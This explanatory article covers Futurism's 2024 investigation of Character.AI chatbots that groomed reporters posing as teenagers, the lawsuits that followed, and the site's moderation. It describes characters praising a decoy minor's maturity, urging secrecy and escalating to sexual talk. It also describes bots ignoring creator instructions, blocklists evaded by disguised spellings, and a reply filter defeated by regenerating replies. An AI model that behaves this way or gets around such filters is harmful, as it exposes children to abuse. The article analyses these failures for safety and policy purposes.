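# Futurism's November 2024 investigation of grooming chatbots on Character.AI

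## Character.AI before the investigation: user-made characters and young users

Character.AI is a website and phone app where people chat with software personas such as anime heroes, therapists, school bullies and billionaires. The company calls these personas characters, and users write most of them. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had built chatbots at Google, founded the company in 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. The service accepted users aged 13 and over.

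In November 2024, reporters posing as teenagers found characters on Character.AI whose public profiles advertised a sexual interest in minors, and which groomed them in conversation. Grooming is how an abuser prepares a minor for sexual abuse, typically by winning trust, urging secrecy and gradually sexualising the contact. The reporters published their findings in Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms drawn mainly from news reports, lists the case as Incident 900.

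### Making and finding a character

The fullest public account of how Character.AI works is in Megan Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). Garcia, who lives in Orlando, Florida, sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. The complaint presents only her side, and its allegations about the company's motives remain unproven. Its description of the product, however, relies mostly on Character.AI's own help pages, and *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) describes much the same process.

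To make a character, a user fills in a form that asks for a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 letters, and a greeting, the message that opens every conversation. A last field, the definition, takes up to 32,000 letters of free text, and the company suggests using it for sample dialogue. The user then chooses whether everyone, people with the link, or only the creator may chat with the character. None of this takes any programming. Only 33% of the characters that Lee and Joseph collected had a description and only 4% had a definition, so a typical character had little more than a name, a tagline and a greeting.

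Apart from the greeting, all of a character's words come from a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The same underlying technology generates the replies of both the anime hero and the therapist, basing each reply on the creator's text and the conversation so far. Creators can see how many chats their character has had, but only the company can read them.

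The model also does not reliably follow a creator's instructions. In June 2024 a tester working for Garcia opened a decoy account (one run by an adult who presents as a minor), gave an age of 13, and built a character with the instruction that she would never kiss or be sexual with anyone. After a few exchanges the character kissed the tester. Another character, which the tester had instructed never to curse, produced a list of curse words on request. A plaintiff selected these few short chats for a lawsuit, so they don't show how often such things happened, but even one is enough to show that a user can't rely on a character's harmless profile to keep the conversation harmless.

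Other users can find public characters by searching the site, browsing the recommendations on its home page, or following a creator whose work they like. Listings show each character's tagline next to its name, so users see how the creator chose to advertise the character before they open a chat.

This arrangement leaves the company with two moderation problems that call for different tools. A profile is published text, much like a post on a social network, so software can scan it as soon as a user saves it. The crudest method is a blocklist, which blocks a profile or message, or sends it for review, if it contains certain words or phrases. Moderators call this work proactive when they find offending material before anyone complains, and reactive when they remove it after a report.

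Conversations are generated as they happen and come out differently each time, so the usual tool is a filter that checks each reply and withholds those that break the rules. Character.AI had one in 2024. That August, Garcia's side ran a second decoy account, again with a stated age of 13. The filter interrupted eight times in just under an hour, but the sexual roleplay continued. Part of the difficulty is that grooming builds up over many messages, and a compliment or a request to keep a secret can easily pass a check that looks at one message at a time. Lee and Joseph make a similar point about the platform in general, that a company can put a warning label on a greeting but cannot easily control where the conversation goes afterwards.

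### What people built

Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, according to New York Times reporting that Lee and Joseph cite, and the average user spent over an hour a day there. Web-traffic estimates put more than half of the users at 24 or younger. That figure includes both teenagers and young adults, and the company refused to tell Futurism what share of its users were under 18.

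The study by Lee and Joseph is the best evidence of what all these people were talking to. Between July 2024 and January 2025, a period that covers the whole Futurism episode, they ran a program that started from the creators featured on the home page, moved on to the accounts those creators followed, and so on. It reached about 1.27 million users and 3 million characters, with at most five characters per user. They analyzed the 2,135,118 greetings that were in English and longer than 50 letters.

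Much of what they found is fan fiction. Between 25.5% and 53.8% of the characters, depending on how strictly they counted, belonged to an identifiable fictional world or celebrity following. Anime and other animated series accounted for 39% of the interactions with these characters. The most popular character in the sample, Scaramouche, had 457 million chats. "Alice the Bully" had 259 million and "Psychologist" had 197 million.

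The top 1.6% of sampled characters, roughly 48,000, received more than 80% of the interactions, while the median character had 373. A moderation team that reviewed only the popular characters would cover most of the traffic but leave almost three million of the sampled characters unreviewed.

Romance was the other big theme. The most popular romantic storyline was the shy school crush, and others involved arranged marriages, mafia bosses, and boyfriends who ranged from supportive to abusive. The user was more often the weaker character than the stronger one. Two annotators who did not know the purpose of the exercise each read 300 greetings. They judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%, and more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%.

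Lee and Joseph did not count predatory characters, and they regard most of the site as relatively benign. They studied the characters' greetings, not the chats that followed. Their sample leans towards active and popular creators and excludes private characters. Still, the results suggest why automatic moderation would be difficult. If a powerful figure pursuing a weaker user is a stock plot, software that looks for that plot will flag a great deal of ordinary romance, and the age of the people involved will matter most.

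### Age limits and rules

Character.AI had very little idea of its users' ages because it relied on self-declaration, meaning that users typed in a birthdate at sign-up and nobody checked it. The minimum age was 13 in the United States. The 2026 wording of ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service* gives a higher minimum of 16 for the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. On 15 August 2024, Garcia's tester entered a birthdate of 15 August 2011, which made the supposed user 13 that day, and the account opened. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found the same reliance on self-declaration the following spring in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). It urged the company to adopt robust age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying age that goes beyond self-declaration.

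When a service doesn't check birthdates, a ten-year-old can claim to be 13 and sign up, and a 14-year-old can claim to be 18 and avoid any protections the company reserves for minors.

According to Garcia, Apple's app store listed Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and up until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. Her evidence includes one-star reviews from younger users who complained that the change had locked them out. That autumn the app was rated 17+, but the company still allowed 13-year-olds, and they could use the website.

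Character.AI's terms of service, as Futurism quoted them, prohibited anything that "constitutes sexual exploitation or abuse of a minor" and explicitly named grooming. They separately banned obscene, pornographic and abusive material. Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots* that, by November 2024, the terms had not been updated for more than a year. The case is therefore about enforcement, since the terms already forbade everything the reporters would object to.

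### August to October 2024

Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had left the company by autumn 2024. On 2 August they told staff about a $2.7 billion deal under which Google would license Character.AI's language model and hire them back, along with about 30 of their employees. (Common Sense Media puts the payment at $3 billion.) The two had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release their earlier chatbot to the public.

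Garcia alleges that Google contributed money, staff and technology to the product and counts as its co-creator, but a Google spokesperson told Futurism that Google had no part in developing the platform, held no ownership stake, and had not used the licensed model in any of its products. Accounts also differ on what Character.AI ran on after the licensing deal. Garcia cites press reports that it stopped building models from scratch and began adapting freely available ones, whereas Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) still described a proprietary model that December.

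The first public scandal of autumn 2024 involved a character based on Jennifer Crecente, whose ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006, during her last year of high school. According to her father, Drew Crecente, in The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), an automatic alert in early October led him to a new online profile of her. Somebody had made a Character.AI character with her full name and yearbook photo, and a biography that presented her as a video game journalist. The offence lay entirely in this published profile. Her uncle, Brian Crecente, brought it to light with a public complaint on 2 October, in a post that The Daily Dot (2024) reproduced. Futurism places the episode in September, but the date on the post shows that it happened in October. The company took the character down and apologised.

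Garcia filed her lawsuit on 22 October. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after turning 14, and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that the chatbots engaged him in sexual conversation although he had mentioned his age, and that one of them kept bringing up suicide after he had mentioned it. She sued the company, its founders and Google for wrongful death, negligence and defective product design, among other claims. Judge Anne Conway threw out part of the case and let the rest go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), taking Garcia's allegations as true, as the law requires at that early stage. The parties later settled without a jury weighing the evidence, and Conway affirmed the dismissal in an order of 7 January 2026, Legal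 Newsline reported.

Within about a day of the filing, Character.AI published a post of "community safety updates", some of which described earlier work. According to the summary in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024), the company had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy over the previous six months. It had also added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases.

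Character.AI also promised to change its model for users under 18 to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely, and to get better at detecting and responding to messages that broke its rules. It promised a revised disclaimer reminding people that they were not talking to a real person, and a notice after an hour on the site. Harrison Dupré later described the pledges about minors as vague.

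The company was more definite about the characters themselves, which it said it was already moderating. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* quotes its claim to conduct "proactive detection and moderation of user-created Characters" using both industry-standard blocklists and its own. The company had just removed a group of characters for violations and would add them to those lists. None of the measures in either summary involved checking a user's age, so the new protections for minors would reach only those who had entered a minor's birthdate. Futurism published its investigation three weeks later.

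## What Futurism tested and found in November 2024

In a small undercover test, Futurism reporters looked for characters whose public profiles seemed alarming and chatted with them while posing as an underage girl. They gave her age as 15 in one chat and 16 in another. They then showed the profiles and chat logs to Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a professor of cyberforensics at Purdue University who studies how online child sex offenders behave.

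Futurism's search for profiles tested how well Character.AI screened what its users published. Its chats with the bots tested how the language model, given such a profile, replies to a user who says she is a minor, and whether the reply filter stops the exchange.

Futurism had recently run a similar test. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalled that shortly after Megan Garcia sued, Futurism found a large number of characters devoted to suicide. Their profiles often claimed skill in suicide prevention while their replies romanticised suicide, so a moderator who read only the profiles could have thought the characters were well-meant. That mistake seems very unlikely with the characters in the November investigation.

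### Anderley, Pastor and "Dads friend Mike"

The profile of a character named Anderley listed "pedophilic and abusive tendencies" and "Nazi sympathies". The character had held more than 1,400 conversations. When the reporters' decoy said she was 15, it called her mature for her age and complimented her profusely. When she raised the age gap, the character said it made no difference but urged her to keep their contact secret.

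Posing as a teenage girl, Futurism also mentioned in passing, as a real teenager might, that she was shy and lonely and wanted to go on a date. The character used these details to push the conversation towards romance and then increasingly explicit sexual talk.

The profile of the character "Pastor" stated an "affinity for younger girls". Without any prompting from the decoy, the character began a scene in which it confessed its attraction to her, touched her and begged her to tell nobody. When the reporters gave her age as 16, its replies turned to her body and how grown-up she was, and became sexual.

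The profile of "Dads friend Mike" described him as a fatherly best friend of the user's dad who often looks after the user. It also described him as "perverted" and as someone who "likes younger girls". The chat opened with the user just home from school and Mike looking after her while her father was at work. It then moved on to touching and a declaration of love.

Futurism did not report that the decoy gave Mike an age, but the opening scene cast any user as a schoolchild in an adult's care, whatever their real age. Better age checks might have kept children away without changing the character itself. The opening scene was probably the character's greeting, which its creator would have written in advance. If so, the company could have scanned it along with the profile.

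When the girl stated her age, Anderley and Pastor both praised her maturity, asked for secrecy, and went on to sexual talk. Anderley's replies also exploited her loneliness. Mike was written as a friend of the family, so he began with the trust that an abuser would otherwise have to build. The filter occasionally withheld a reply, but the conversations continued.

The software could do all of this without any predatory intent. The model uses whatever a user discloses as material for its next reply, which is how a harmless romantic character would come to ask about a user's lonely weekend. But the model treated "I'm 15" in much the same way, as another personal detail to build a compliment on, when it should have stopped.

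### Seigfried-Spellar's assessment

Seigfried-Spellar was unusually well qualified to judge the logs. Purdue University's *Algorithm tool works to silence online chatroom sex predators* (2018) describes the Chat Analysis Triage Tool, a project she led to help police pick out the offenders most likely to arrange a meeting with a child. Her later research, which Purdue University (2024) summarised in a talk notice, compares how different kinds of offender groom minors and what they reveal about themselves in chats.

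She told Futurism that the characters' messages were "definitely grooming behavior" and said of the profiles, "I can't believe how blatant it is." When the offender is human, the word grooming implies an aim. According to the university's notice, about a third of online child sex offenders want sex with the minor in the real world. A chatbot has no such aim and cannot meet anyone. Her judgement is best understood as a description of the messages a child would see, which followed the course that a human abuser's would.

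She feared that children who used the chatbots would get used to a romanticised version of abuse, and so would be less alarmed when a real adult tried the same approach. She also worried that a potential offender who found a character like Anderley might conclude that other people shared his interests and feel emboldened to act on them. Or he might use the character to improve his technique, which she described as "learning how to groom."

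These are an expert's concerns, and the investigation did not measure any of them. Measuring them would require following young users over time or studying offenders directly. The evidence is most relevant to the concern about desensitised children, because the logs show what a child would have read. The reporters never posed as an adult offender, so their chats provide little evidence about the other two concerns. In all three named cases the chatbot also played the adult, so an offender could have learned from its example but would not have practised the adult's role himself.

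### How far the evidence goes

Futurism's central finding is solid. It found several public profiles whose wording left little room for interpretation, and Character.AI later agreed that the characters it removed had broken its rules. In the two chats where Futurism reported telling the character that the user was under 18, the character continued its sexual advances.

The investigation can't show how common such characters were. Futurism wrote of "numerous" characters that seemed designed for scenarios of child sexual abuse, but described only a few. It did not report how many characters it opened or how many of them behaved acceptably. The reporters searched for bad profiles, which is a sensible way to find out whether any exist but can't be used to estimate their share. Lee and Joseph's survey of the platform doesn't provide that estimate either. Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a March 2025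 study that tried to categorise harmful character chatbots, noted that earlier discussion had focused on individual cases of harm.

Futurism reported no comparison chats in which the decoy gave an adult age, and none in which the 15-year-old decoy talked to characters with innocent profiles. Without these, it is unclear how much of the grooming came from the characters' profiles and how much from the model's general tendency to turn romantic. That tendency may have contributed a lot, since the character that Garcia's tester had forbidden to kiss anyone did so anyway.

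The reporters told the characters the girl's age in conversation, but saying "I'm 15" in the chat was not enough to protect the user. Futurism did not publish the birthdate the reporters had entered at sign-up, so the chats do not show whether the changed model for under-18s that the company promised in October had failed, had yet to take effect, or did not apply to this account.

Anderley had 1,400 conversations, but one person can start many, and some may have been the creator's own tests. Some of the users were surely adults, and even a figure for the share of minors on the whole platform would not show how many of Anderley's users were minors. If the counts are comparable, Anderley had more conversations than the median character in Lee and Joseph's sample but far fewer than the site's most popular characters. Teenagers quite possibly talked to it, but the investigation did not identify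 any who did.

The investigation also did not identify a child whom these characters had harmed. The only "minor" in the published chats was an adult reporter posing as one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, tracks AI harms in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "AI incident" as an event that involves actual harm and an "AI hazard" as one that is potentially harmful. Taken alone, the decoy chats are a hazard by that definition.

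### Incident 900

The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the case as an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database uses a wider definition, under which an alleged harm or near harm is enough. However, they advise editors that an offensive chatbot reply does not automatically qualify, and to look for something more, such as repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. The decoy chats would be borderline under that advice, which came nearly two years after the events. The editors have since attached a Washington Post report about a real girl, which makes the entry easier to defend.

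The AI Incident Database's *Incident 900* entry is dated 13 November 2024. This is presumably when Futurism's article came out, since Futurism did not date its chats or the creation of the characters. Atherton and McGregor prefer the date of the harmful event and use a publication date only as a last resort, so they probably had nothing better here. The entry's date is therefore not a reliable guide to when the characters went online.

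The entry's title describes Character.AI as "allegedly" hosting "openly predatory chatbots targeting minors". The database records sources' claims without judging them, so "allegedly" is standard wording and doesn't suggest that the editors doubted Futurism. The word is arguably too cautious here, since the company had in effect admitted hosting the chatbots. "Targeting minors" is a little strong. The profiles described the characters as interested in young girls, but users had to open the chats themselves.

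The oddest part of the entry is its classification, which puts the case under "exposure to toxic content", with AI as the main cause and the intent as "unintentional". A large language model assigned these labels, not an editor. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool, which has the model summarise news reports on each incident and assign categories from a scheme developed at MIT. Mylius acknowledges that the tool still misclassifies some incidents.

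The "toxic content" label is reasonable, since the AI Incident Database defines it to include harmful, abusive and inappropriate material. The other two labels, for cause and intent, are harder to accept. Under the same definitions, AI is the main cause when the risk comes from something the system does, such as generating harmful content, and a human is the main cause when it comes from human actions, such as "intentional malicious design". Intent depends on whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

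People wrote these profiles, including the one that listed "pedophilic and abusive tendencies," and the model produced replies to match. The writers' motives are unknown, and one of them may have thought of the character as a villain in a dark story, but they plainly expected the result to be a predatory character. Character.AI blamed the user who had made the characters it removed.

The same tool labelled two other cases of user-made characters differently. *Incident 899* in the AI Incident Database covers characters modelled on school shooters and their victims, which Futurism also reported on, and *Incident 814* covers a character modelled on Jennifer Crecente, a murdered teenager.

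| Entry | What users made | Who deployed it | Main cause | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 900 | Characters with a declared sexual interest in minors | Left blank | AI | Unintentional |
| Incident 899 | Characters of school shooters and their victims | Character.AI users | Human | Intentional |
| Incident 814 | A character of Jennifer Crecente | Character.AI | Human | Other |

These differences are hard to justify, because in each case a user wrote a persona that broke the rules and the company published it. The labels are supposed to reflect how the reports present the cause, so the wording of the articles may explain some of the variation. Futurism's article on the predatory characters is mostly about their replies and the company's failures, with almost nothing about who made the characters.

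There is still some case for the labels "AI" and "unintentional." The creator wrote a profile, but the model wrote the messages to a girl who had said she was 15. Character.AI's rules forbade such messages, so from the company's side the outcome was a failure. The scheme allows only one main cause and one intent per incident, but this case involved both a persona that someone wrote on purpose and a safeguard that did not work.

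A scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would handle it better. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* lists "AI misuse" among the intentional harms and failures of human oversight among the unintentional ones. Writing the profile would count as misuse, and leaving it online would count as a failure of human oversight.

The school-shooter characters and the predatory ones have different labels in the database, so a researcher who filters for harm that humans caused intentionally will find the first group and miss the second. Mylius hopes such data will inform policy, but recommends treating its patterns as illustrative until further checks of the tool are complete.

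## The removals, the company's reply and the criticism of its moderation

Futurism sent Character.AI detailed questions about the characters before publishing. A crisis PR firm replied and asked Futurism to attribute its words to a "Character.AI spokesperson". The firm wrote that the user who made the characters had "grossly violated our policies" and that the company had removed the characters. It also conceded that a number of related terms or phrases "should have been caught during our proactive moderation", and said the company had made "immediate product changes as a result". It named neither the terms nor the changes, so outsiders could not check them directly.

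The reporters searched the site again and easily found "Creepy Teacher", whose profile described a "sexist, manipulative, and abusive teacher", and "Your Uncle", a "creepy and perverted Character" who enjoyed making people uncomfortable. As quoted, neither profile mentions an interest in children, so these two are weaker evidence than Anderley or Pastor. They also found "Dads friend Mike" still online, which was more embarrassing because the company had said the characters on Futurism's original list, including this one, were gone.

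The Mike chatbot disappeared after Futurism asked why it was still there. In its second reply, Character.AI repeated its earlier passage about blocklists almost word for word and promised to look at the new names. It did not explain the oversight.

About a day after the story appeared, Harrison Dupré found "Your Uncle" still live, with more than 80,000 conversations, nearly 60 times Anderley's total. She also quoted another line from its profile, which said the character "always tries to force himself upon you". That looks like a plain breach of the company's ban on non-consensual sexual content, a rule Anderson had listed in October. The company didn't need to detect the character, because it already had the name in an email.

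Character.AI and Google distanced themselves from each other. Character.AI's PR firm said there was "no ongoing relationship" with Google, only a one-time licence completed in August. When pressed about the founders, it confirmed that they and other members of the model-training research team had joined Google, but said the vast majority of employees had stayed. Google said it could not speak to Character.AI's "systems or safeguards" and described its own approach to generative AI as extremely cautious. Futurism's Victor Tangermann reported in *Google-Backed AI Startup Announces Plans to Stop Grooming Teenagers* that Google went further in December, calling the two firms "completely separate" and "unrelated".

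"Separate" fairly describes who ran the site, though "unrelated" is a stretch for a company that had just paid for a licence and the founders' return. But the failures in this case involved rules that Character.AI wrote and moderation that it operated. Seigfried-Spellar said that a company claiming to have protective measures should actually use them. She expected little to change without pressure from the public and the government.

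### Why the blocklists missed the profiles

Futurism argued that a simple text filter would have flagged the wording of Anderley's profile. The company largely conceded this when it admitted that it had missed terms.

The company had already described its blocklists in the October post that TechRadar quoted, so it is also hard to blame the lack of a tool. A profile containing the word "pedophilic" still got past the blocklists. The word may not have been on a list, or the software may have checked names but not descriptions, or only new profiles. It may also have flagged Anderley correctly, but nobody reviewed the flag. Each of these faults needs a different fix, and the company didn't say which one it had.

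The company defended itself mainly by pointing to scale, saying that its team moderates "the hundreds of thousands of Characters created on the platform every day". This could mean that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, or that the team moderates hundreds of thousands a day out of all the characters on the site. If users created 300,000 a day, that would come to about 110 million a year.

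Under either interpretation, there are too many profiles for people to read. The company later called itself "a small team" in a blog post quoted in THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). But software can search 300,000 short profiles for a few hundred words very cheaply. The main expense is the staff time spent on false alarms.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users create 300,000 profiles a day and the blocklist wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewers would check 300 profiles needlessly each day. At five minutes each, this would take 25 hours, or slightly more than three people's working day. If the list wrongly flagged 1%, the reviews would need about 30 people. The company therefore has good reason to choose the blocked words carefully, but scale is a poor excuse for missing "pedophilic", because very few harmless profiles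 would contain it.

Other words are harder to block. "Nazi" belongs in a history tutor's profile, and "abusive" belongs in many of the dark romances that Lee and Joseph found on the site. Pastor's "affinity for younger girls" and Mike's "likes younger girls" are alarming but contain no single word that a list could catch, and a creator can reword such phrases in dozens of ways. In these cases, a blocklist works better if it sends profiles to a reviewer instead of deleting them automatically.

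Creators can also evade a list on purpose. *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, attaches the complaint that A.F. and another Texas parent filed against Character.AI in December 2024. The complaint cites a later Futurism story, from 25 November, about a character called "4n4 Coach". The name is a disguised spelling of "ana", online shorthand for anorexia, and the character's cheerful profile described helping people reach their "ideal body shape". A list containing "anorexia" would have missed both the name and the profile's wording.

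After Futurism reported on suicide-themed characters, Character.AI appeared to crack down on the term "suicide" in profiles. But Harrison Dupré could still continue old chats and start new ones with some of those characters.

Checking profiles for suspicious words would not catch every abusive character, because some profiles contain none. In Garcia's decoy test of August 2024, the site recommended a character named "CEO" to the supposed 13-year-old. According to the Texas complaint, the tester wrote 80 words in the whole chat, at first the sort of thing a child might say to a parent, while the character produced 4,135 words and turned the scene into sexual abuse.

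Software can look at more than individual words. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) put 5,000 test questions to characters on each of 16 platforms, including Character.AI. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ordinary language models. Unsafe answers were correlated with features such as a character's occupation, personality and relationship to the user, and the researchers trained a model to identify less safe characters from such features.

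Wei and colleagues' model scored 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged characters that are in fact less safe with the share of less-safe characters that get flagged. If the two shares were equal, about one flag in five would be wrong and the model would miss about one less-safe character in five. That is useful for deciding which profiles a person should read first, but too unreliable for automatic deletion. The researchers opened a new chat for every question and covered 16 kinds of unsafe content, from fraud to defamation, so their result doesn't show that such a model would spot a character that grooms someone over half an hour.

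### Why the reply filter did not end the chats

When the filter did catch something in Futurism's chats, a pop-up with a frowning face told the 15-year-old user that the site had withheld the character's reply. It asked her to "please make sure" that chats followed the guidelines, even though the character had written the offending message. The site then invited her to generate another reply, and she could keep doing so until one got through.

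Checking replies one at a time is weak protection even if the filter is fairly accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the filter stops 80% of bad replies and that each attempt is independent. It would stop five bad replies in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so at least one would get through about two times out of three. A filter that stops 95% would stop five in a row about 77% of the time but twenty in a row only about 36% of the time, and a long chat gives it at least twenty chances to fail.

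Real attempts aren't independent, because five versions of the same reply resemble each other. A filter that recognises the first may well recognise the rest, and a retry may also produce something harmless. But retrying also tends to select suggestive wording that stays just within the limit, since any reply that appears is one the filter did not recognise. The arithmetic leaves out this effect, and such wording is still harmful in a grooming conversation.

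A check on the whole conversation could combine facts from separate messages. The user has said she is 15, the character has called her mature and asked her to keep a secret, and the filter has already intervened twice. Any one of these might be innocent, but together they would justify ending the chat and referring the character to a moderator.

Checking across accounts would reveal more. If one character sets off the filter with many users, the problem probably lies in the character. If one creator has made several banned characters, a moderator should review the rest of that person's work. The company's statement blamed "the user", in the singular, for the characters Futurism had reported. If the company meant a single person, reviewing that person's account might have uncovered all of the characters, including Mike.

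These wider checks would make mistakes too. An adult may write a school drama and say "I'm 15" in character, which would be hard for software to tell from a real disclosure. Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, told Axios that models for entertainment have to be "fun to talk to", and a site that ended every dark story would lose much of its appeal. But wrongly ending an adult's chat does much less harm than continuing a sexual one with a child, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms when a user has stated an age under 18.

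### The Texas lawsuit and the new safety features

A.F. and the second parent sued Character.AI, its founders and Google on 9 December 2024. A.F. alleges that the chatbots encouraged her autistic son, 17 when she sued, to cut himself, involved him in sexual conversations, and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to their limits on his screen time. The second parent alleges that the chatbots exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexual content. The parents asked the court to take the service offline until the company could show it had fixed the defects.

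The families attached Futurism's November investigation to their lawsuit as an exhibit, but their summary of it makes a serious error. It says Anderley was talking with "a 15-year-old girl", when the user was an adult reporter on a decoy account. The error doesn't affect the harm the families allege to their own children, but anyone who knows the investigation only through the lawsuit will think it found a real victim.

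A.F. told the Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had forced the dispute into arbitration. She said it had relied on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. By then he was living in a residential treatment centre.

Character.AI announced new safety features on 12 December, three days after the parents sued. The main one was a separate language model for users under 18 that gave more conservative replies, especially on romance. TechCrunch's *Amid lawsuits and criticism, Character AI unveils new safety tools for teens* reported that the company was also developing new classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, for users' messages and characters' replies. The company restricted users from editing a character's replies because edits influenced what the model wrote next.

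A more cautious model should produce fewer bad replies in the first place, before a filter has to catch them. Jerry Ruoti, the head of trust and safety, told TechCrunch that the classifiers blocked things like non-consensual sexual content and graphic descriptions of sexual acts. The early stages of grooming contain neither, so the classifiers are less obviously suited to detecting it.

The company also said it would end conversations, which had not happened in Futurism's chats. CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* reports that the measure applied to people who submitted content that broke the rules, and that the company thought users often provoked bad replies deliberately. Some surely did, but Pastor had started his scene unprompted, so the girl's messages would not have triggered the measure.

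The remaining features were aimed at parents and at time spent on the site. Minors would have less control than adults over the hourly notice promised in October. TechCrunch quoted an estimate from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that the average user spent 98 minutes a day on the app, so many people would see the notice. Parental controls followed on 25 March 2025 as a weekly email. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) says the email included the teenager's average daily time, the characters they talked to most, and the time spent with each. It left out the chats themselves. A parent might well have asked questions about "Dads friend Mike", but would have learned very little from names like "Pastor" or "CEO".

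Early in 2025 the company also stopped minors from using many of its best-known characters. Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* describes how Futurism tested this with accounts set to ages 14, 16, 17 and over 18. The adult account could open characters from *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games* and ones based on Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish, but the three younger accounts could open none of them.

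This block worked, but it addressed a different danger. Famous characters featured in both lawsuits. In the Texas case, a chatbot based on Eilish had allegedly criticised the parents of A.F.'s son. Dupré suggested that the company might be trying to limit its legal liability, which seems likely, though the company did not answer her questions. Anderley, Pastor and Mike were not famous characters, so a ban on characters based on celebrities and popular fiction would have left them available to a 14-year-old.

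All these protections for minors also depended on the birthdate users entered. A spokesperson told CBS News that the site stopped people from trying again after failing the age check. That blocks a 12-year-old who enters her real birthdate and then tries a false one, but not one who lies the first time. Dupré noted that the company had not promised to verify users' ages. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reported that its testers had easily got around Character.AI's protections for teenagers. The company nevertheless kept open-ended chat available to minors until 25 November 2025, the cut-off date given by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

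### How much Futurism's reporting changed

Dupré wrote that the company had issued its 2024 safety updates "in response to litigation and Futurism's reporting". Because she was writing for Futurism, the claim about its own reporting needs closer scrutiny.

The November investigation can't have prompted the most important change, the model for minors, because the company had already promised it in October, right after Garcia sued. The company repeated the promise in a "roadmap" that, according to Harrison Dupré's 14 November coverage, came out on 13 November, the same day as Futurism's story. The company knew from the reporters' questions that the story was coming, and may have timed the roadmap to soften its impact. But the roadmap closely matched the October pledges, including the revised disclaimer and the hourly notice, and still gave no firm dates.

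The Texas lawsuit can't have prompted the work either, although the December announcement came only three days after it. The company told Axios that it had developed the model over the past month, and it had spoken to TechCrunch about the new features before details of the Texas case emerged. Garcia's lawsuit is the most likely starting point. Futurism's story may have sped up the work, since "the past month" begins at about the time it was published, but the same dates would fit a company that was carrying out its October plan.

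The evidence of Futurism's influence is much stronger for the profiles. The company thanked the reporters for pointing out the characters, removed them (Mike only after a second email), and said it had changed its product as a result.

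## Later tests, the limits on minors and the bankruptcy, 2025 to 2026

Character.AI removed the characters Futurism had named, but a much larger test in 2025 found the same behaviour in characters not chosen for alarming profiles. ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group for parents, ran the test with the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Their report, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published that September, describes about 50 hours of chats in which adult researchers posed as children.

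The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten characters that would appeal to each of them, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They registered four of the children at their stated ages. The fifth, Olivia, was 12 and too young for the site, so they registered her as 13. In every chat, they stated the child's age within the first five minutes. After 15 minutes with each of the 50 characters, they dropped those that gave only perfunctory replies and held longer conversations with the other 26.

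They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. Grooming and sexual exploitation was the largest of five categories, with 296 interactions. A character playing a 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old, and several characters told children to hide the relationship from their parents. Excessive praise was also common, as it had been with Anderley and Pastor.

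The researchers counted each harmful reply as one interaction, however long it was. A single sexual scene could add dozens to the total of 296, which is not a count of predatory characters or conversations. The researchers also raised sensitive topics themselves in some chats and spent most of their time with characters they had chosen for being talkative. The total is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary child would receive such replies.

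Character.AI replied that such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior". That is a fair objection to the rate but a weak defence of the safeguards, which should work even for a 14-year-old whose behaviour isn't typical. Choosing popular characters that a child would like is also closer to typical behaviour than Futurism's searches for alarming profiles.

The test also fills two gaps in Futurism's evidence, because it covered ordinary characters and used accounts with known birthdates. Every account had a minor's birthdate, so the more cautious model for under-18s should have applied. That model still allowed sexual conversations with users who had been honest about being minors.

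Even the block on characters based on real people was incomplete. Harrison Dupré had found that it worked early in 2025, but ParentsTogether Action quotes a Timothée Chalamet character promising to kiss a 12-year-old and a Chappell Roan character telling a 14-year-old that age is just a number.

The researchers also published a character of their own, which went live immediately with no sign of a safety review. Software may have scanned the profile, but probably no person looked at it first.

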